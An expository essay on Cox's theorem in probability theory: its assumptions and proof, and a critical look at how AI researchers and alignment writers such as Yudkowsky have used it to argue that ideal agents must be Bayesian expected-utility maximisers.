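# Cox's theorem and the claim that ideal agents must be Bayesian

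## What does Cox's theorem say?

Cox's theorem is a result in the foundations of probability theory about degrees of plausibility, numbers that express how believable a proposition is given some information. If a system of such numbers meets certain requirements, a change of scale turns it into a system of ordinary probabilities. The physicist Richard Cox gave the first version in *Probability, Frequency, and Reasonable Expectation* (1946). Other writers have since spelled out assumptions he left implicit and weakened some of the others, and the name now covers all these variants.

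Cox's theorem attracts interest well beyond statistics because people use it to argue that an ideal agent, human or artificial, must be Bayesian. Roughly, a Bayesian has degrees of belief, treats them as probabilities, and revises them by a fixed rule as evidence arrives. How much of this claim the theorem supports depends on exactly what it assumes and what it proves.

### Probability without frequencies or bets

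Cox argued that the rules of probability follow from properties one might want in any system of plausible reasoning. His argument didn't rely on frequencies or betting, the bases used by two other schools. In orthodox statistics, a die has a probability of 1/6 of landing on 1 because about a sixth of the throws in a long series land that way, and a proposition with no such series has no probability. Another school defines a person's degree of belief as the price at which they would buy or sell a bet, and the rules of probability as the ones that protect them from certain loss. Van Horn (2003), in *Constructing a logic of plausible inference*, explains that a frequentist may fairly ask why rules for handling frequencies should suit degrees of plausibility, and Cox's argument offers an answer.

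In *The Algebra of Probable Inference* (1961), a short book that grew out of the paper, Cox frames the problem as a reply to the logician John Venn, who had doubted that conclusions from testimony, memory, analogy and long calculation all obey the same laws. Cox looked for what they share. A long bank statement is less likely than a short one to be right at the end, because a single slip in the adding makes the total wrong, and a long run of luck at cards is less likely than a short one for much the same reason. Testimony works this way too. Sir John Maundeville reported in his *Travels* that Noah's Ark was still visible on Mount Ararat on a clear day. To believe him, one must find it plausible that he wrote from memory and not from imagination; then, if he did, that his memory was accurate; and then, if it was, that he or his informants had really seen the Ark. The plausibility of the whole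 report depends on the plausibility of each step, judged on the assumption that the earlier steps hold.

The physicist E. T. Jaynes (1996), in *Probability Theory*, a draft of the book that came out in 2003, recast Cox's argument as a design problem. Imagine building a robot that reasons from incomplete information about propositions, each of them definitely true or false. What should its designers want from it? Jaynes lists three "desiderata", a word he prefers to "axioms" because they state goals and do not assert that anything is true:

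- Real numbers represent the robot's degrees of plausibility.
- Its reasoning agrees qualitatively with common sense, so that news which makes A more plausible makes not-A less plausible.
- It reasons consistently. If it can reach a conclusion by two routes, both give the same answer; it ignores none of its relevant evidence; and equivalent states of knowledge get equivalent plausibilities.

Jaynes avoids disputes about human psychology by describing a robot. He takes no position on whether human minds contain such numbers, and he invites readers who dislike the robot's reasoning to design a different robot.

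### "Not" and "and"

The theorem's basic notion is conditional plausibility, written (A | X), which is how plausible proposition A is given the information X. Jaynes illustrates why X matters with a policeman who hears a burglar alarm and sees a masked man crawl out of a jeweller's broken window with a bag of jewellery. The policeman immediately concludes that the man is dishonest. But if every policeman saw such scenes several times a night, and the man turned out to be innocent every time, policemen would soon learn to ignore them. The proposition and the scene are the same in both cases, so the difference in plausibility comes entirely from the background information.

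Ordinary probability theory also uses the vertical bar, but usually defines conditional probability in terms of other probabilities. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Interpretations of Probability* gives the usual definition of the probability of A given B as the probability of "A and B" divided by the probability of B, provided the probability of B is above zero. So the probability that a die landed on 1, given that it landed on an odd number, is 1/6 divided by 1/2, or 1/3. Cox had no probabilities to divide at the outset, so he took conditional plausibility as basic and derived the ratio formula at the end.

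Two assumptions carry most of the argument. According to Cox's axiom about "not", the plausibility of A on given information settles the plausibility of not-A on the same information. In symbols, there is some function S such that

(not-A | X) = S(A | X).

His axiom about "and" generalises the bank statement and the Ark. The plausibility of "A and B" depends on two things only, the plausibility of A and the plausibility of B on the assumption that A is true:

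(A and B | X) = F((A | X), (B | A, X)).

Here (B | A, X) is the plausibility of B given both A and the information X. So far, the functions S and F are almost unrestricted, so F need not be multiplication and S need not be subtraction from 1.

F must depend on the plausibility of B *given A*, not just the plausibility of B, as an example from Jaynes shows. It is quite plausible that the next person one meets has a blue left eye, and quite plausible that this person has a brown right eye, but hardly plausible that both are true. Blue eyes and black hair are also each quite plausible, and one person could plausibly have both. A rule that used only the separate plausibilities could not distinguish these pairs.

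The proof also needs some less obvious assumptions. One, called density, requires that the plausibilities actually held come arbitrarily close to every possible combination of values. The computer scientist Joseph Halpern constructed a counterexample to the theorem without this assumption.

### The conclusion, and a reasoner who stores squares

Grant all the requirements, and there is a scale on which the rules for "and" and "not" take a familiar form. In Van Horn's version, some continuous, strictly increasing function p converts every plausibility into a number from 0 to 1. It gives 0 to whatever the information shows to be false and 1 to whatever it shows to be true, and it satisfies

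p(A and B | X) = p(A | X) × p(B | A, X), the product rule, and

p(not-A | X) = 1 − p(A | X), the sum rule.

The rest of elementary probability follows from these two rules. "A or B" is the denial of "not-A and not-B", so the rules give p(A or B | X) = p(A | X) + p(B | X) − p(A and B | X). When p(A | X) is above zero, dividing the product rule by it gives the textbook formula for conditional probability, p(B | A and X) = p(A and B | X) / p(A | X).

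Under the assumptions of Cox's theorem, plausibilities are isomorphic to probabilities, meaning that a one-to-one rescaling converts them into probabilities, as percentages convert into fractions. This is slightly weaker than saying that plausibilities are probabilities. For example, suppose a reasoner stores the square of each probability. Where an ordinary Bayesian assigns 0.5 to A and 0.6 to B given A, this reasoner stores 0.25 and 0.36, and multiplies them to get 0.09 for "A and B". The square root of 0.09 is 0.3, which is the probability the ordinary Bayesian gets by multiplying 0.5 by 0.6.

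Its rule for "not" looks odder. It has to take the square root, subtract from 1 and square again, so a proposition stored at 0.36 has a negation stored at 0.16. Those add up to 0.52. Anyone who checked the stored numbers against the sum rule would think the reasoner was broken, when in fact it agrees with the ordinary Bayesian about everything and only keeps its books in different units. Percentages make the same point with the oddity in the other rule:

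| What the reasoner stores | A | B given A | A and B | Rule for "and" | Rule for "not" |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| The probability | 0.5 | 0.6 | 0.3 | xy | 1 − x |
| Its square | 0.25 | 0.36 | 0.09 | xy | (1 − √x)² |
| A percentage | 50 | 60 | 30 | xy/100 | 100 − x |

Cox didn't think the choice of scale mattered much. He names the square of a probability as an equally good measure. He compares the choice to measuring the pitch of a staircase, which can be given as an angle or as a ratio of rise to run, though the steepness is the same either way. Jaynes compares it to the choice of the Kelvin scale of temperature, which physicists prefer because their laws look simplest in it. Changing the scale would change the design of his robot's memory circuits but not its outward behaviour.

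*Uncertainty quantification in mechanics* (2026), a recent example of the theorem in use, states that the probability calculus is the only consistent extension of logic to partial truths "up to a constant exponent". The exponent remains free even after "and" has become plain multiplication, because raising every probability to the same power leaves the product rule intact. Setting it to 1 is a convention that gives the sum rule its simple form.

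The product and sum rules also don't determine the actual probabilities. One forecaster can give rain a probability of 0.1 and another 0.9 without either breaking the rules. To get definite numbers, Jaynes uses another part of his consistency requirement, that equivalent states of knowledge must be assigned equivalent plausibilities. If the robot knows that exactly one of n possibilities is true, and has no reason to favour any of them, then relabelling them doesn't change its state of knowledge, so it must give each a probability of 1/n. If an urn holds ten balls, three of them black, the robot gives drawing a black ball a probability of 3/10. Most real information is less symmetrical, and Jaynes regarded how to translate information into starting probabilities as an open research problem.

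### Three meanings of "coherent"

Much of the confusion about what the theorem supports comes from the word "coherent", which has several meanings. *Relative plausibility versus probabilism* (2026), a paper on proof in court, applies it to plausibilities that meet Cox's requirements. *Eclectic Notes on Uncertainty, Information, and Classical Dynamics* (2024) calls a person coherent if no one can make a Dutch book against them, meaning a set of bets, each acceptable to the person, that together guarantee a loss. Writers on AI alignment often apply the word to preferences instead, and call an agent coherent if its choices fit expected utility, the average of the utilities of an option's possible outcomes, weighted by their probabilities. Such an agent is indifferent between 5 units of utility for sure and an even chance of 10 or none, because both have an expected utility of 5.

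Cox's consistency and coherence in betting are different properties. Suppose the reasoner who stores squares uses its stored numbers as prices for bets. It gives A a probability of 0.5, so it stores 0.25 for A and 0.25 for not-A. It will therefore sell two tickets for 25p each, one that pays £1 if A is true and one that pays £1 if A is false. A customer who buys both pays 50p and collects £1 whatever happens. This is a Dutch book, even though the reasoner meets Cox's requirements. The reasoner can avoid it by taking square roots before trading, but the reason for using that scale and no other comes from the bets. *Eclectic Notes* says in passing that Cox's consistency automatically brings coherence in betting, which seems right for the rescaled numbers but wrong for the raw ones.

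An agent can have degrees of belief that obey the laws of probability and still judge every option by its worst possible outcome. Such an agent accepts a bet only if no outcome would lose it money, so the bets it accepts can never add up to a certain loss. It prefers £1 to nothing, but it is indifferent between nothing and a bet that pays £1 if a fair coin lands heads, because the worst outcome of the bet is nothing. Under expected utility, the value of the bet would have to be halfway between that of £1 and that of nothing, so no choice of utilities fits this agent's preferences. The agent is therefore coherent by the standards of Cox's theorem and the Dutch book argument, but not by that of expected utility.

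### Four claims inside "ideal agents must be Bayesian"

The statement that ideal agents must be Bayesian combines four claims: an ideal agent's beliefs are numbers, those numbers are probabilities, they change by conditionalization, and the agent's actions maximise expected utility. Cox's theorem relates to each of these differently.

Cox's theorem assumes that degrees of belief are real numbers. In his preface, Jaynes is careful to say that the rules are unique *if* real numbers represent degrees of plausibility. He grants the premise for an engineering reason, which is that his imagined robot has to store its plausibilities in some physical quantity, such as a voltage. Van Horn calls the premise arguably the most fundamental difference between the Bayesian approach and its rivals. Some of those rivals describe belief in a proposition with two numbers, one for how far the evidence supports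 it and one for how far the evidence supports its denial. Using a single number also implies that any two propositions are comparable, so that either one is more plausible than the other or they are equally plausible.

Cox's theorem is a serious argument for probabilism, the view that a rational agent's credences, or degrees of belief, obey the probability axioms, though it shows only that such credences can be rescaled to obey them. Van Horn points out that any system not isomorphic to probability must violate at least one of the theorem's requirements, so a critic has to say which one an ideal agent may violate.

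Conditionalization is a rule for how credences change over time. It requires an agent that learns E to adopt as its new credence in H its previous credence in H given E. Suppose an agent has credence 0.5 in A and 0.3 in "A and B". By the product rule, its credence in B given A is 0.6, so if it learns only A, conditionalization requires its credence in B to become 0.6. If it moves to 0.9 instead, its credences can still obey the product and sum rules both before and after the change, because those rules relate only credences held at the same time.

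It is easy to slide past this gap. *From Hume to Jaynes* (2025) derives Bayes's rule,

p(A | B, C) = p(B | A, C) × p(A | C) / p(B | C),

from the product rule and the fact that "A and B" means the same as "B and A". It then presents the formula as the only consistent way to assign degrees of belief when the evidence changes. The algebra is correct, but it yields a rule for learning only if the agent's plausibilities depend on its information alone, and in the same way before and after the news. Jaynes designs his robot to be like that. For agents in general it is an extra assumption.

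Cox's theorem is even further from establishing that agents must maximize expected utility, because its requirements don't mention options, outcomes or preferences. Jaynes notes that people judge news by its desirability, importance and moral rightness as well as its plausibility. His theory of inference covers only plausibility, and he treats decision theory in separate chapters later in the book. Van Horn mentions expected utility when discussing the requirements, but as a practical reason for using single numbers, since theories with two numbers per proposition lack such a simple decision rule. He is using convenience in making decisions to support a form of belief, whereas supporting the slogan would require an argument from the form of belief to how agents should choose. Two agents could share every probability and both satisfy Cox's requirements even if one took the option with the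 highest expected utility and the other took the one with the lowest.

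## What have rationalist and AI alignment writers claimed on its strength?

Writers who appeal to Cox's theorem seldom distinguish between these four claims. At a minimum they claim, as Van Horn does in *From Propositional Logic to Plausible Reasoning* (2017), that any system meeting Cox's requirements is "just probability theory in disguise". Some also conclude that every rival method is a mistake, and a few use the theorem in arguments about how a very advanced AI would choose. The practice began in AI research more than twenty years before the founding of LessWrong, a forum on rationality and AI whose writers later adopted it.

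### The AI debate of the 1980s

In the mid-1980s, AI researchers were building expert systems, programs that applied rules gathered from specialists. Many rules held only some of the time, and researchers disagreed about how a program should handle that. Fuzzy logic allowed degrees of truth between 0 and 1. Dempster-Shafer theory gave each proposition two numbers. The medical program MYCIN attached a "certainty factor" to each rule, expressing how much the evidence should change belief in the hypothesis.

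Cheeseman (1985), in *In Defense of Probability*, argued that these inventions were unnecessary and that "probability is all that is needed". Most of his paper has nothing to do with Cox. He thought people had given up on probability because they took it to mean frequency, which left them unable to assign a probability when a patient had a combination of symptoms no earlier patient had shown.

One of Cheeseman's cases is, in Cox's terms, a dispute over the axiom about "not". An expert agrees that three observations make it 0.7 probable that a bacterium is *Streptococcus*, but is reluctant to accept that it is therefore 0.3 probable that it isn't, because the observations were supposed to be evidence for *Streptococcus*. The designers of certainty factors concluded that a program should collect the evidence for and against a hypothesis separately. Cheeseman replies that they had forgotten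 the probability before the observations. If belief in *Streptococcus* rose from 0.01 to 0.7, then belief in its denial fell from 0.99 to 0.3, and none of the evidence counted against the hypothesis.

Cheeseman later brings in Cox, listing six requirements for degrees of plausibility, including representation by a real number, agreement with logic at the extremes, and independence from the order of evaluation. Once a reader accepts the list, he writes, "all the degrees of freedom have been used up". He concludes that a formalism using a single real number must either be equivalent to probability or break a requirement, and he names fuzzy set theory as one that breaks them. He extends this conclusion to theories with two numbers, arguing that probabilities of probabilities can serve the same purpose. Cox's theorem doesn't support that extension, because its first premise is that a single real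 number represents plausibility. The theorem also leaves the starting probabilities open, so some degrees of freedom remain. Cheeseman recognizes that assigning these probabilities is the main source of difficulty, and he does it with the principle of maximum entropy, which spreads belief as evenly as the known facts allow.

In *A Framework for Comparing Alternative Formalisms for Plausible Reasoning*, Horvitz, Heckerman and Langlotz (1986) complained that Cox's result had stayed obscure for forty years. They restated it with seven properties and drew a more careful, conditional conclusion that anyone who accepts the properties must accept probability, so anyone who prefers a rival must reject or change at least one of them. They then used the list to identify where rivals differ from probability. One version of fuzzy logic drops the property that propositions be clear enough for an all-knowing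 observer to judge them true or false. Another gives "A and B" the smaller of the values for A and B, ignoring how A bears on B. In Jaynes's example, this rule would make it quite plausible that someone has a blue left eye and a brown right eye, because each is plausible on its own. The original certainty factors were inconsistent because their definition made the order of the evidence matter, but their rule for combining evidence did not.

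Dempster-Shafer theory gets the most interesting diagnosis. Fred speaks truthfully 80% of the time and carelessly the other 20%, and he says that the streets are slippery. The theory assigns "slippery" a belief of 0.8 and a "plausibility" of 1 (a technical term there, unrelated to Cox's). A Bayesian can't get started without two more numbers, the prior probability r that the streets are slippery and the probability s that Fred is right when he speaks carelessly. The answer is then

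(0.8r + 0.2rs) / (0.8r + 0.2rs + 0.2(1 − r)(1 − s)).

If r and s are both 0.5, this comes to 0.9. If r is only 0.1, it comes to 0.5. According to Horvitz and colleagues, the real disagreement is about whether a reasoner can always supply such numbers. Cox's theorem assumes an answer to that question, so the theorem can't settle the disagreement.

They also limited their defense to what they called "belief entailment", the consistent assignment of some beliefs in light of others. They treated choosing which propositions to think about and finding the initial beliefs as separate problems. They didn't use the theorem to argue for any theory of action.

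In 1988, Cheeseman called Cox's result the "strongest argument for use of standard (Bayesian) probability theory", as quoted in Halpern's *A Counterexample to Theorems of Cox and Fine* (2011, first published in 1996). Greiner's *Against the Unjustified Use of Probabilities* (1988) disputed another of Cheeseman's papers. Halpern also wrote a reply, *Let Many Flowers Bloom*, and the blogger gusl has reposted its opening.

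By 2013 the claim had grown. In *The Relevance of Proofs of the Rationality of Probability Theory*, Davis reports that advocates of probabilistic methods in AI and psychology often call probability the only rational way to handle uncertainty, and maximising expected utility the only rational way to decide. They say this is a mathematical theorem, and cite Cox along with Bruno de Finetti, whose result concerns bets, and Leonard Savage, whose result concerns choices. Only Savage's result has expected utility in its conclusion, so LessWrong writers are not the only ones who attach expected utility to Cox's theorem. Davis accepts the premises for the sake of argument, but thinks the proofs add "only very moderately" to the case for expecting probabilistic models to be useful.

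### A law that binds approximations

Eliezer Yudkowsky, the AI alignment writer who founded LessWrong, put the case to a general audience in *Beautiful Probability*, an essay from the late 2000s. In his opening example, taken from Jaynes, two medical researchers test the same treatment, and each stops with 70 cures among 100 patients. One had planned to stop at 100 patients, while the other had planned to continue until the data showed a cure rate definitely above 60%. Traditional methods treat these as different experiments and may find one result statistically significant and the other not.

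A Bayesian asks how probable the data are under each hypothesis. If the true cure rate is p, any particular sequence of 70 cures and 30 failures has probability p⁷⁰(1 − p)³⁰. The researcher's plan affects which sequences could have ended the trial, but their number doesn't depend on p, so it cancels when one hypothesis is compared with another. The data favour a cure rate of 70% over one of 60% by a factor of

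(0.7/0.6)⁷⁰ × (0.3/0.4)³⁰ ≈ 8.7

in both trials. Yudkowsky concludes that if the traditional methods give two answers, at least one of them has thrown away information or done the wrong sum.

He expects one right answer because of Cox's theorem. He cites it as showing that any representation of uncertainty that obeys certain constraints must map onto probability, and remarks that coherent mathematics is great "but unique math is even better". That is a fair description of the theorem, but the uniqueness covers less than the example might suggest. Two Bayesians who began with different opinions of the treatment would agree on the factor of 8.7 but could still disagree about whether it works.

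The essay then states the theorem's contrapositive, that "anything that is not Bayesian must fail one of the coherency tests". This follows from the theorem if "Bayesian" means isomorphic to probability. Yudkowsky adds that the failure opens a reasoner to punishments such as Dutch books, which Cox's theorem does not show. The reasoner who stores squares passes Cox's tests but is still open to a Dutch book, and a reasoner who fails one of the tests can avoid Dutch books by declining to bet. Any claim that breaking a requirement is a mistake for some other reason needs a separate argument.

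Yudkowsky grants that the exact Bayesian calculation is often impossible, and he doesn't claim that people or machines should always calculate as Bayesians. An imagined opponent asks why one shouldn't then "let many flowers bloom". Yudkowsky answers with the slogan "Think laws, not tools" and a comparison with the Carnot engine, an ideal heat engine whose efficiency no engine running between the same two temperatures can exceed. Nobody can put a Carnot engine in a car, but the second law of thermodynamics still applies to cars. He holds that an approximation works to the extent that it approximates the ideal Bayesian calculation, whether or not its user knows how it does so. For example, linear regression gives the line that a Bayesian would pick as the best single estimate if the errors followed a bell curve and all lines were equally probable beforehand. Regularised regression, which pulls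 the weights towards zero and often works better, corresponds to starting with a bell-shaped prior over the weights.

Put this way, the appeal survives the complaint that no real reasoner is Bayesian. But it needs a measure of how far a reasoner falls short of the ideal, which Cox's theorem can't provide. In thermodynamics, an engineer can use efficiency to say how far an engine falls short of the ideal and what the shortfall wastes. Cox's theorem only separates systems that meet all the requirements from systems that break at least one. *Contra Yudkowsky's Ideal Bayesian* raises this problem directly. It uses "coherence" to mean always updating by conditionalization, and says that people usually argue for coherence through Cox's theorem or Dutch books. It calls coherence "a very brittle thing" because a reasoner who is approximately Bayesian still violates the conditions of those results.

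Another worry is that a method's success may have a Bayesian explanation that is useless. Davis imagines a job test with ten questions and a pass mark of five. The employer hires 90% of those who pass and rejects 90% of those who fail. Alice, who isn't a probabilist, writes a program that predicts an offer for anyone scoring five or more, and it is right 90% of the time. Doug, who believes in probabilistic models, writes one in which the outcome follows the pass mark with probability 0.9 and is reversed with probability 0.1. His model is legitimate but adds essentially nothing to Alice's. Yudkowsky could therefore be right that her program's success has a Bayesian explanation, even though Alice would have no use for it.

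*Against strong bayesianism* quotes Yudkowsky's claim about approximations as the position it opposes, and discusses Blockhead, the philosopher Ned Block's imaginary AI that consists only of a gigantic lookup table. If the table contains the best action for every sequence of inputs that could arrive in the next million years, Blockhead will act like an ideal agent for that long. Someone could correctly explain its success by its agreement with the ideal, but would learn nothing from this about how to build an intelligent machine.

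### Cox's theorem in the case for expected utility

Yudkowsky is more ambitious in *Coherent decisions imply consistent utilities* (2017), written for Arbital, a website of explanations of mathematics and AI alignment. He asks how anyone who has never seen a sufficiently advanced AI could know that it would reason in probabilities or act on a utility function. He begins his answer with someone who prefers onion pizza to pineapple, pineapple to mushroom, and mushroom to onion. This person will pay a penny to exchange a mushroom slice for pineapple, then exchange the pineapple for onion and the onion for mushroom at no charge. They now have the slice they started with and a penny less. Doing nothing would have been better, so their strategy was dominated.

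The essay doesn't use Cox's theorem in this demonstration or the ones that follow. Cox starts from belief and leaves action out, whereas Yudkowsky starts from action and says that, from the standpoint of coherence theorems, starting from probability would be backwards. He supposes that an agent multiplies the utilities of outcomes by weights, and then asks what the weights must be like. Suppose they are 0.6 for heads and 0.7 for tails, and the agent is offered 0.8 of an apple if a coin lands heads and 0.8 if it lands tails, in return for one apple. It values the offer at 0.6 × 0.8 + 0.7 × 0.8 = 1.04 apples, so it gives up a whole apple for a guaranteed 0.8 of one.

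Cox's requirements allow a pair of numbers like that because they don't fix the scale. The apple trade shows that such numbers make bad weights for outcomes, but not that the beliefs they encode are faulty. The essay's sum rule is a condition on how an agent trades, while the sum rule in Cox's theorem has the same form but is only a convenient choice of scale.

The essay gets the product rule from trading too. Someone prices a £1 ticket on Q at 60p, a £1 ticket on P that is void unless Q happens at 70p, and a £1 ticket on "P and Q" at 20p, when the first two prices imply 42p. A customer who sells them ten of each of the first two tickets and buys ten of the third makes £4 if Q fails and £1 if Q happens, whatever becomes of P. (Yudkowsky's version is in dollars.)

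Yudkowsky says that the real argument for expected utility, as far as he understands it, is Abraham Wald's complete class theorem. Roughly, this states that any rule for acting on observations either matches what a Bayesian with some prior would do or does worse than some Bayesian rule. He mentions Cox only in the conclusion, where he says that his demonstrations "aren't the professional-grade coherence theorems", which have names like Cox's theorem and the complete class theorem. He then describes "multiple spotlights all shining on the same core mathematical structure", which he identifies as expected utility. Two paragraphs after naming Cox, he offers probabilities, utility functions and expected utility as "one obvious candidate" for how a sufficiently advanced AI might look.

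Yudkowsky's paraphrase of Cox's theorem ends in an isomorphism between states of belief and "classical probabilities" and contains no utilities, though a hurried reader could easily think Cox had proved something about utility. A fairer reading starts from Yudkowsky's early remark that probability and expected utility are "a package deal", with Cox's theorem supporting the half about belief and other results supporting the rest. He also claims less in the essay than its title suggests. He concedes in a footnote that nothing in it is really a coherence theorem, only intuitive arguments that one ought to exist. In the conclusion he offers an "interim answer" about how an AI would look to people who couldn't catch it running in circles, which is a weaker claim than one about its inner workings. Even so, he says of the whole family of theorems that those who don't fit the mathematical structure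 they describe must be visibly shooting themselves in the foot, and Cox's theorem doesn't show that such people harm themselves.

Arbital's *Coherence theorems*, a companion page, comes close to acknowledging the difference. It first defines coherence theorems as saying that an agent's beliefs or behaviour must be viewable as consistent in some way, "or else penalty Y happens". It then adds another class, theorems that map beliefs with certain properties onto a mathematical structure, and places Cox's theorem there. Its example is an agent that stores odds, where 3 to 1 is a probability of 3/4 in other notation. On AI, the page argues that whatever process makes an AI very powerful will have removed the self-defeating behaviour that humans could notice, so the AI will probably look to us as if it had a consistent utility function and probabilistic beliefs. Cox's theorem can add little to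 that argument, which needs penalties because without them the process would have nothing to remove.

Both texts paraphrase the theorem as if it were a result about learning. They present its leading assumption as the requirement that an agent end up with the same beliefs whether it sees evidence A before B or B before A. Arbital summarizes the remaining assumptions as "plus some other stuff". But Cox's axioms relate plausibilities on given information and don't describe an agent that updates.

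Order-independence is also a weak condition on its own. An agent can satisfy it and still underrate evidence. When a fact is k times as probable if H is true as it is if H is false, conditionalization multiplies the odds on H by k, but this agent multiplies them by √k. Suppose it starts at even odds and learns two independent facts, one with k = 4 and the other with k = 9. Its odds go to 2 to 1 or 3 to 1, depending on which fact it learns first, and then to 6 to 1 in either case. Conditionalization would take it to 36 to 1. The agent's odds correspond to probabilities at every stage, but neither update follows conditionalization.

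None of the main texts derives expected utility from Cox's theorem alone. The table sorts these texts by the four component claims and by the source of support for each claim.

| Text | Beliefs are numbers | The numbers are probabilities | They change by conditionalization | Choices maximise expected utility |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Horvitz and colleagues | Assumed | From Cox | Bayes's theorem, from Cox | Not claimed |
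| Cheeseman | Assumed | From Cox | Bayes's theorem, from Cox | Borrowed from decision theory |
| *Beautiful Probability* | Taken for granted | From Cox | Asserted | Not claimed |
| *Coherent decisions imply consistent utilities* | From choices | From bets, with Cox named in support | From Wald | From choices and Wald, with Cox named alongside |
| Arbital | Taken for granted | From Cox and Dutch books | From Wald | From other theorems on the list |

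### Narrower readings and the appeal today

Other alignment writers have drawn weaker conclusions from the theorem. On one view, it is a foundation for probability alone, and perhaps the most basic one, because it helps explain why the same laws appear whether one starts from frequencies, bets or data compression. It doesn't concern agents or utilities, so expected utility needs a separate argument.

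On a related view, the theorem counts in favour of probabilism because its assumptions are about what a plausibility depends on. Someone can agree that the plausibility of "not A" depends on the plausibility of A without having decided that the two should add up to 1. The argument also doesn't involve bets, so it avoids the objection that one can always refuse to bet, but critics can then ask why anyone should care about its requirements. Some people who find the theorem persuasive for these reasons have admitted that they don't understand how its proof works.

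In at least one area of technical alignment research, betting arguments have been more influential than Cox's theorem. That area is the study of logical uncertainty, which deals with degrees of belief in mathematical statements that nobody has yet proved or refuted. Its best-known criterion treats a reasoner's credences as market prices and requires that no efficient trader can exploit them without limit, which is similar to the Dutch book condition.

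It is hard to say how often people now appeal to Cox directly. *Lesson plan*, an undated teaching outline on Bayesianism, puts his theorem last in a list of supporting arguments, after Dutch books, the complete class theorem and several others. LessWrong posts from as recently as February and March 2026 link to *Coherent decisions imply consistent utilities*, including one about the independence axiom, an assumption behind expected utility. Those links show that people still read and argue about the essay, but they are weak evidence that people appeal to Cox, because the essay names him only once, in a sentence about what the real theorems are called.

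## Which assumptions does the proof need, and where does each enter?

The first half of the proof of Cox's theorem shows that the rule for "and", the function F, must amount to multiplication on some suitable scale. The second half shows that the rule for "not" must then amount to subtraction from 1, after one more change of scale. Cox never collected his assumptions in one place, and Halpern, in *Cox's Theorem Revisited* (1999), found it hard to work out what Cox thought he needed. The logician Jeff Paris collected them in *The Uncertain Reasoner's Companion* (1994), and Halpern calls Paris's proof the only correct and rigorous one he knows of that states every hypothesis clearly.

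To keep the arithmetic simple, we can assume that plausibilities run from 0 for the impossible to 1 for the certain. This loses no generality because, as Van Horn points out, a function such as the arctangent maps any scale of real numbers into a finite interval without changing the order.

### One plausibility, worked out twice

Take Sir John Maundeville's report of the Ark again. Let A be the proposition that he wrote from memory, B that his memory was accurate, and C that he or his informants had really seen the Ark. The propositions A, "A and B" and "A and B and C" are nested, meaning that each can be true only if the one before it is true. Three plausibilities describe the steps along the chain:

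x = (A | X), y = (B | A, X), z = (C | A, B, X).

There are two ways to work out how plausible the whole report is. One can combine A with B, which gives F(x, y), and then bring in C, which gives F(F(x, y), z). Or one can suppose that A is true, combine B with C on that supposition to get F(y, z), and then bring in A, which gives F(x, F(y, z)). Since "(A and B) and C" is the same proposition as "A and (B and C)", a consistent reasoner has to get the same number both ways:

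F(x, F(y, z)) = F(F(x, y), z).

This is the associativity equation. Multiplication satisfies it, but averaging doesn't. If x, y and z are 0.5, 0.6 and 0.9, a reasoner who averages gets 0.725 by combining A with B first, and 0.625 by combining B with C first.

These few lines already use several assumptions. One is that each plausibility is a single real number, so any two can be compared. Halpern thinks this is a strong assumption. Another is that the same function F, which takes only two inputs, applies at every step. The last two are that equivalent propositions get equal plausibilities, and that learning B and then C leaves a reasoner with the same information as learning "B and C" at once. Van Horn lists these two as a separate requirement of agreement with ordinary logic, and they seem the hardest to dispute.

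### Multiplication in disguise

Plain multiplication isn't the only rule that satisfies the equation. Another is

F(x, y) = xy / (x + y − xy).

Given two inputs of 1/2, the function returns 1/3, where multiplication would return 1/4. Combining the result with another 1/2 gives 1/4, and doing so again gives 1/5. When two numbers in the sequence 1/2, 1/3, 1/4, 1/5 and so on are combined, their positions add. For example, the second and third numbers combine to give the fifth, 1/6, because together they are made from five copies of 1/2, and associativity means the grouping doesn't matter.

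One can build such a ruler for any F that is continuous and strictly increasing. The first mark is some plausibility c between 0 and 1, and the later marks come from repeatedly combining c with itself. Combining a mark with a certainty leaves it unchanged, so if F is strictly increasing, combining it with c gives a lower number. Each mark is therefore lower than the last, and the marks approach 0. Continuity lets one subdivide the ruler. As h rises from 0 to 1, F(h, h) rises continuously from 0 to 1, so it equals c for some h, and that h is the half mark (2/3 in the example). Quarter marks and eighth marks follow in the same way, until every plausibility x above 0 has a position g(x), and combining two plausibilities adds their positions.

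To turn the addition into multiplication, define w(x) as 1 halved once for every mark, or 2^(−g(x)). Then

w(F(x, y)) = w(x) × w(y).

In the example, the position of x is 1/x − 1, so the plausibilities 1/2, 1/3 and 1/4 have w-values of 1/2, 1/4 and 1/8. Combining plausibilities with the example's formula is therefore equivalent to multiplying their w-values.

The mathematician János Aczél proved the general result without assuming that F has derivatives. His proof fills eleven pages, so Jaynes gives a shorter proof by Cox that does assume derivatives. It uses G(x, y), the rate at which F changes with its second input divided by the rate at which it changes with its first. Differentiating the associativity equation shows that the product G(x, y) × G(y, z) doesn't depend on y, so G(x, y) must have the form r × H(x)/H(y) for some function H and some constant r. Integrating gives w(F(x, y)) =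 w(x) × w(y)^r, and putting this back into the associativity equation shows that r is 1.

Jaynes states the cancelling step without proof. A reader supplied one in *book club update chapter 2 of probability theory*, a LessWrong reading group's thread. The proof sets z to 1, so G(x, y) × G(y, 1) depends on x alone, and G(x, y) is therefore a function of x divided by a function of y. But *The Cox Theorem*, a paper that traces the associativity step to the theory of topological semigroups, warns that the complete proof "is not simple" even assuming continuity.

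Without strict increase, repeatedly combining a value with itself may never produce a new value. Suppose a reasoner gives "A and B" the smaller of the two inputs. This rule is continuous and associative, and its output never falls when an input rises, but combining c with c gives c. No rescaling can turn the rule into multiplication, because w(c) would have to equal w(c) × w(c) for every c, which is true only when w(c) is 0 or 1. Halpern credits Didier Dubois and Henri Prade with an example that uses this rule, together with 1 − x for "not". The example satisfies both of Cox's axioms but isn't isomorphic to probability.

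The proof needs strict increase, but Van Horn also defends it by appeal to intuition. He imagines news that makes A more plausible and leaves the plausibility of B given A unchanged. Surely "A and B" shouldn't become less plausible, and many people think it should become more plausible. Under the smaller-of-two rule, if B given A stays at 0.4, raising A from 0.7 to 0.9 leaves "A and B" at 0.4. Van Horn admits that some people see nothing wrong with that. He defends continuity similarly, saying that many people would find it unnatural if a tiny rise in the plausibility of A made the plausibility of "A and B" jump. A member of the LessWrong reading group asked whether such a jump would be unacceptable or just undesirable. It seems to be just undesirable, since no contradiction follows from it.

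### The rule for "not"

On the new scale, conjunction corresponds to multiplication. Let S be the function that gives the w-value of not-A from the w-value of A. The proof assumes that such a function exists, and Van Horn says this assumption is closely tied to representing plausibility by a single number. If the plausibilities of A and not-A could vary independently, describing a reasoner's uncertainty about A would take two numbers.

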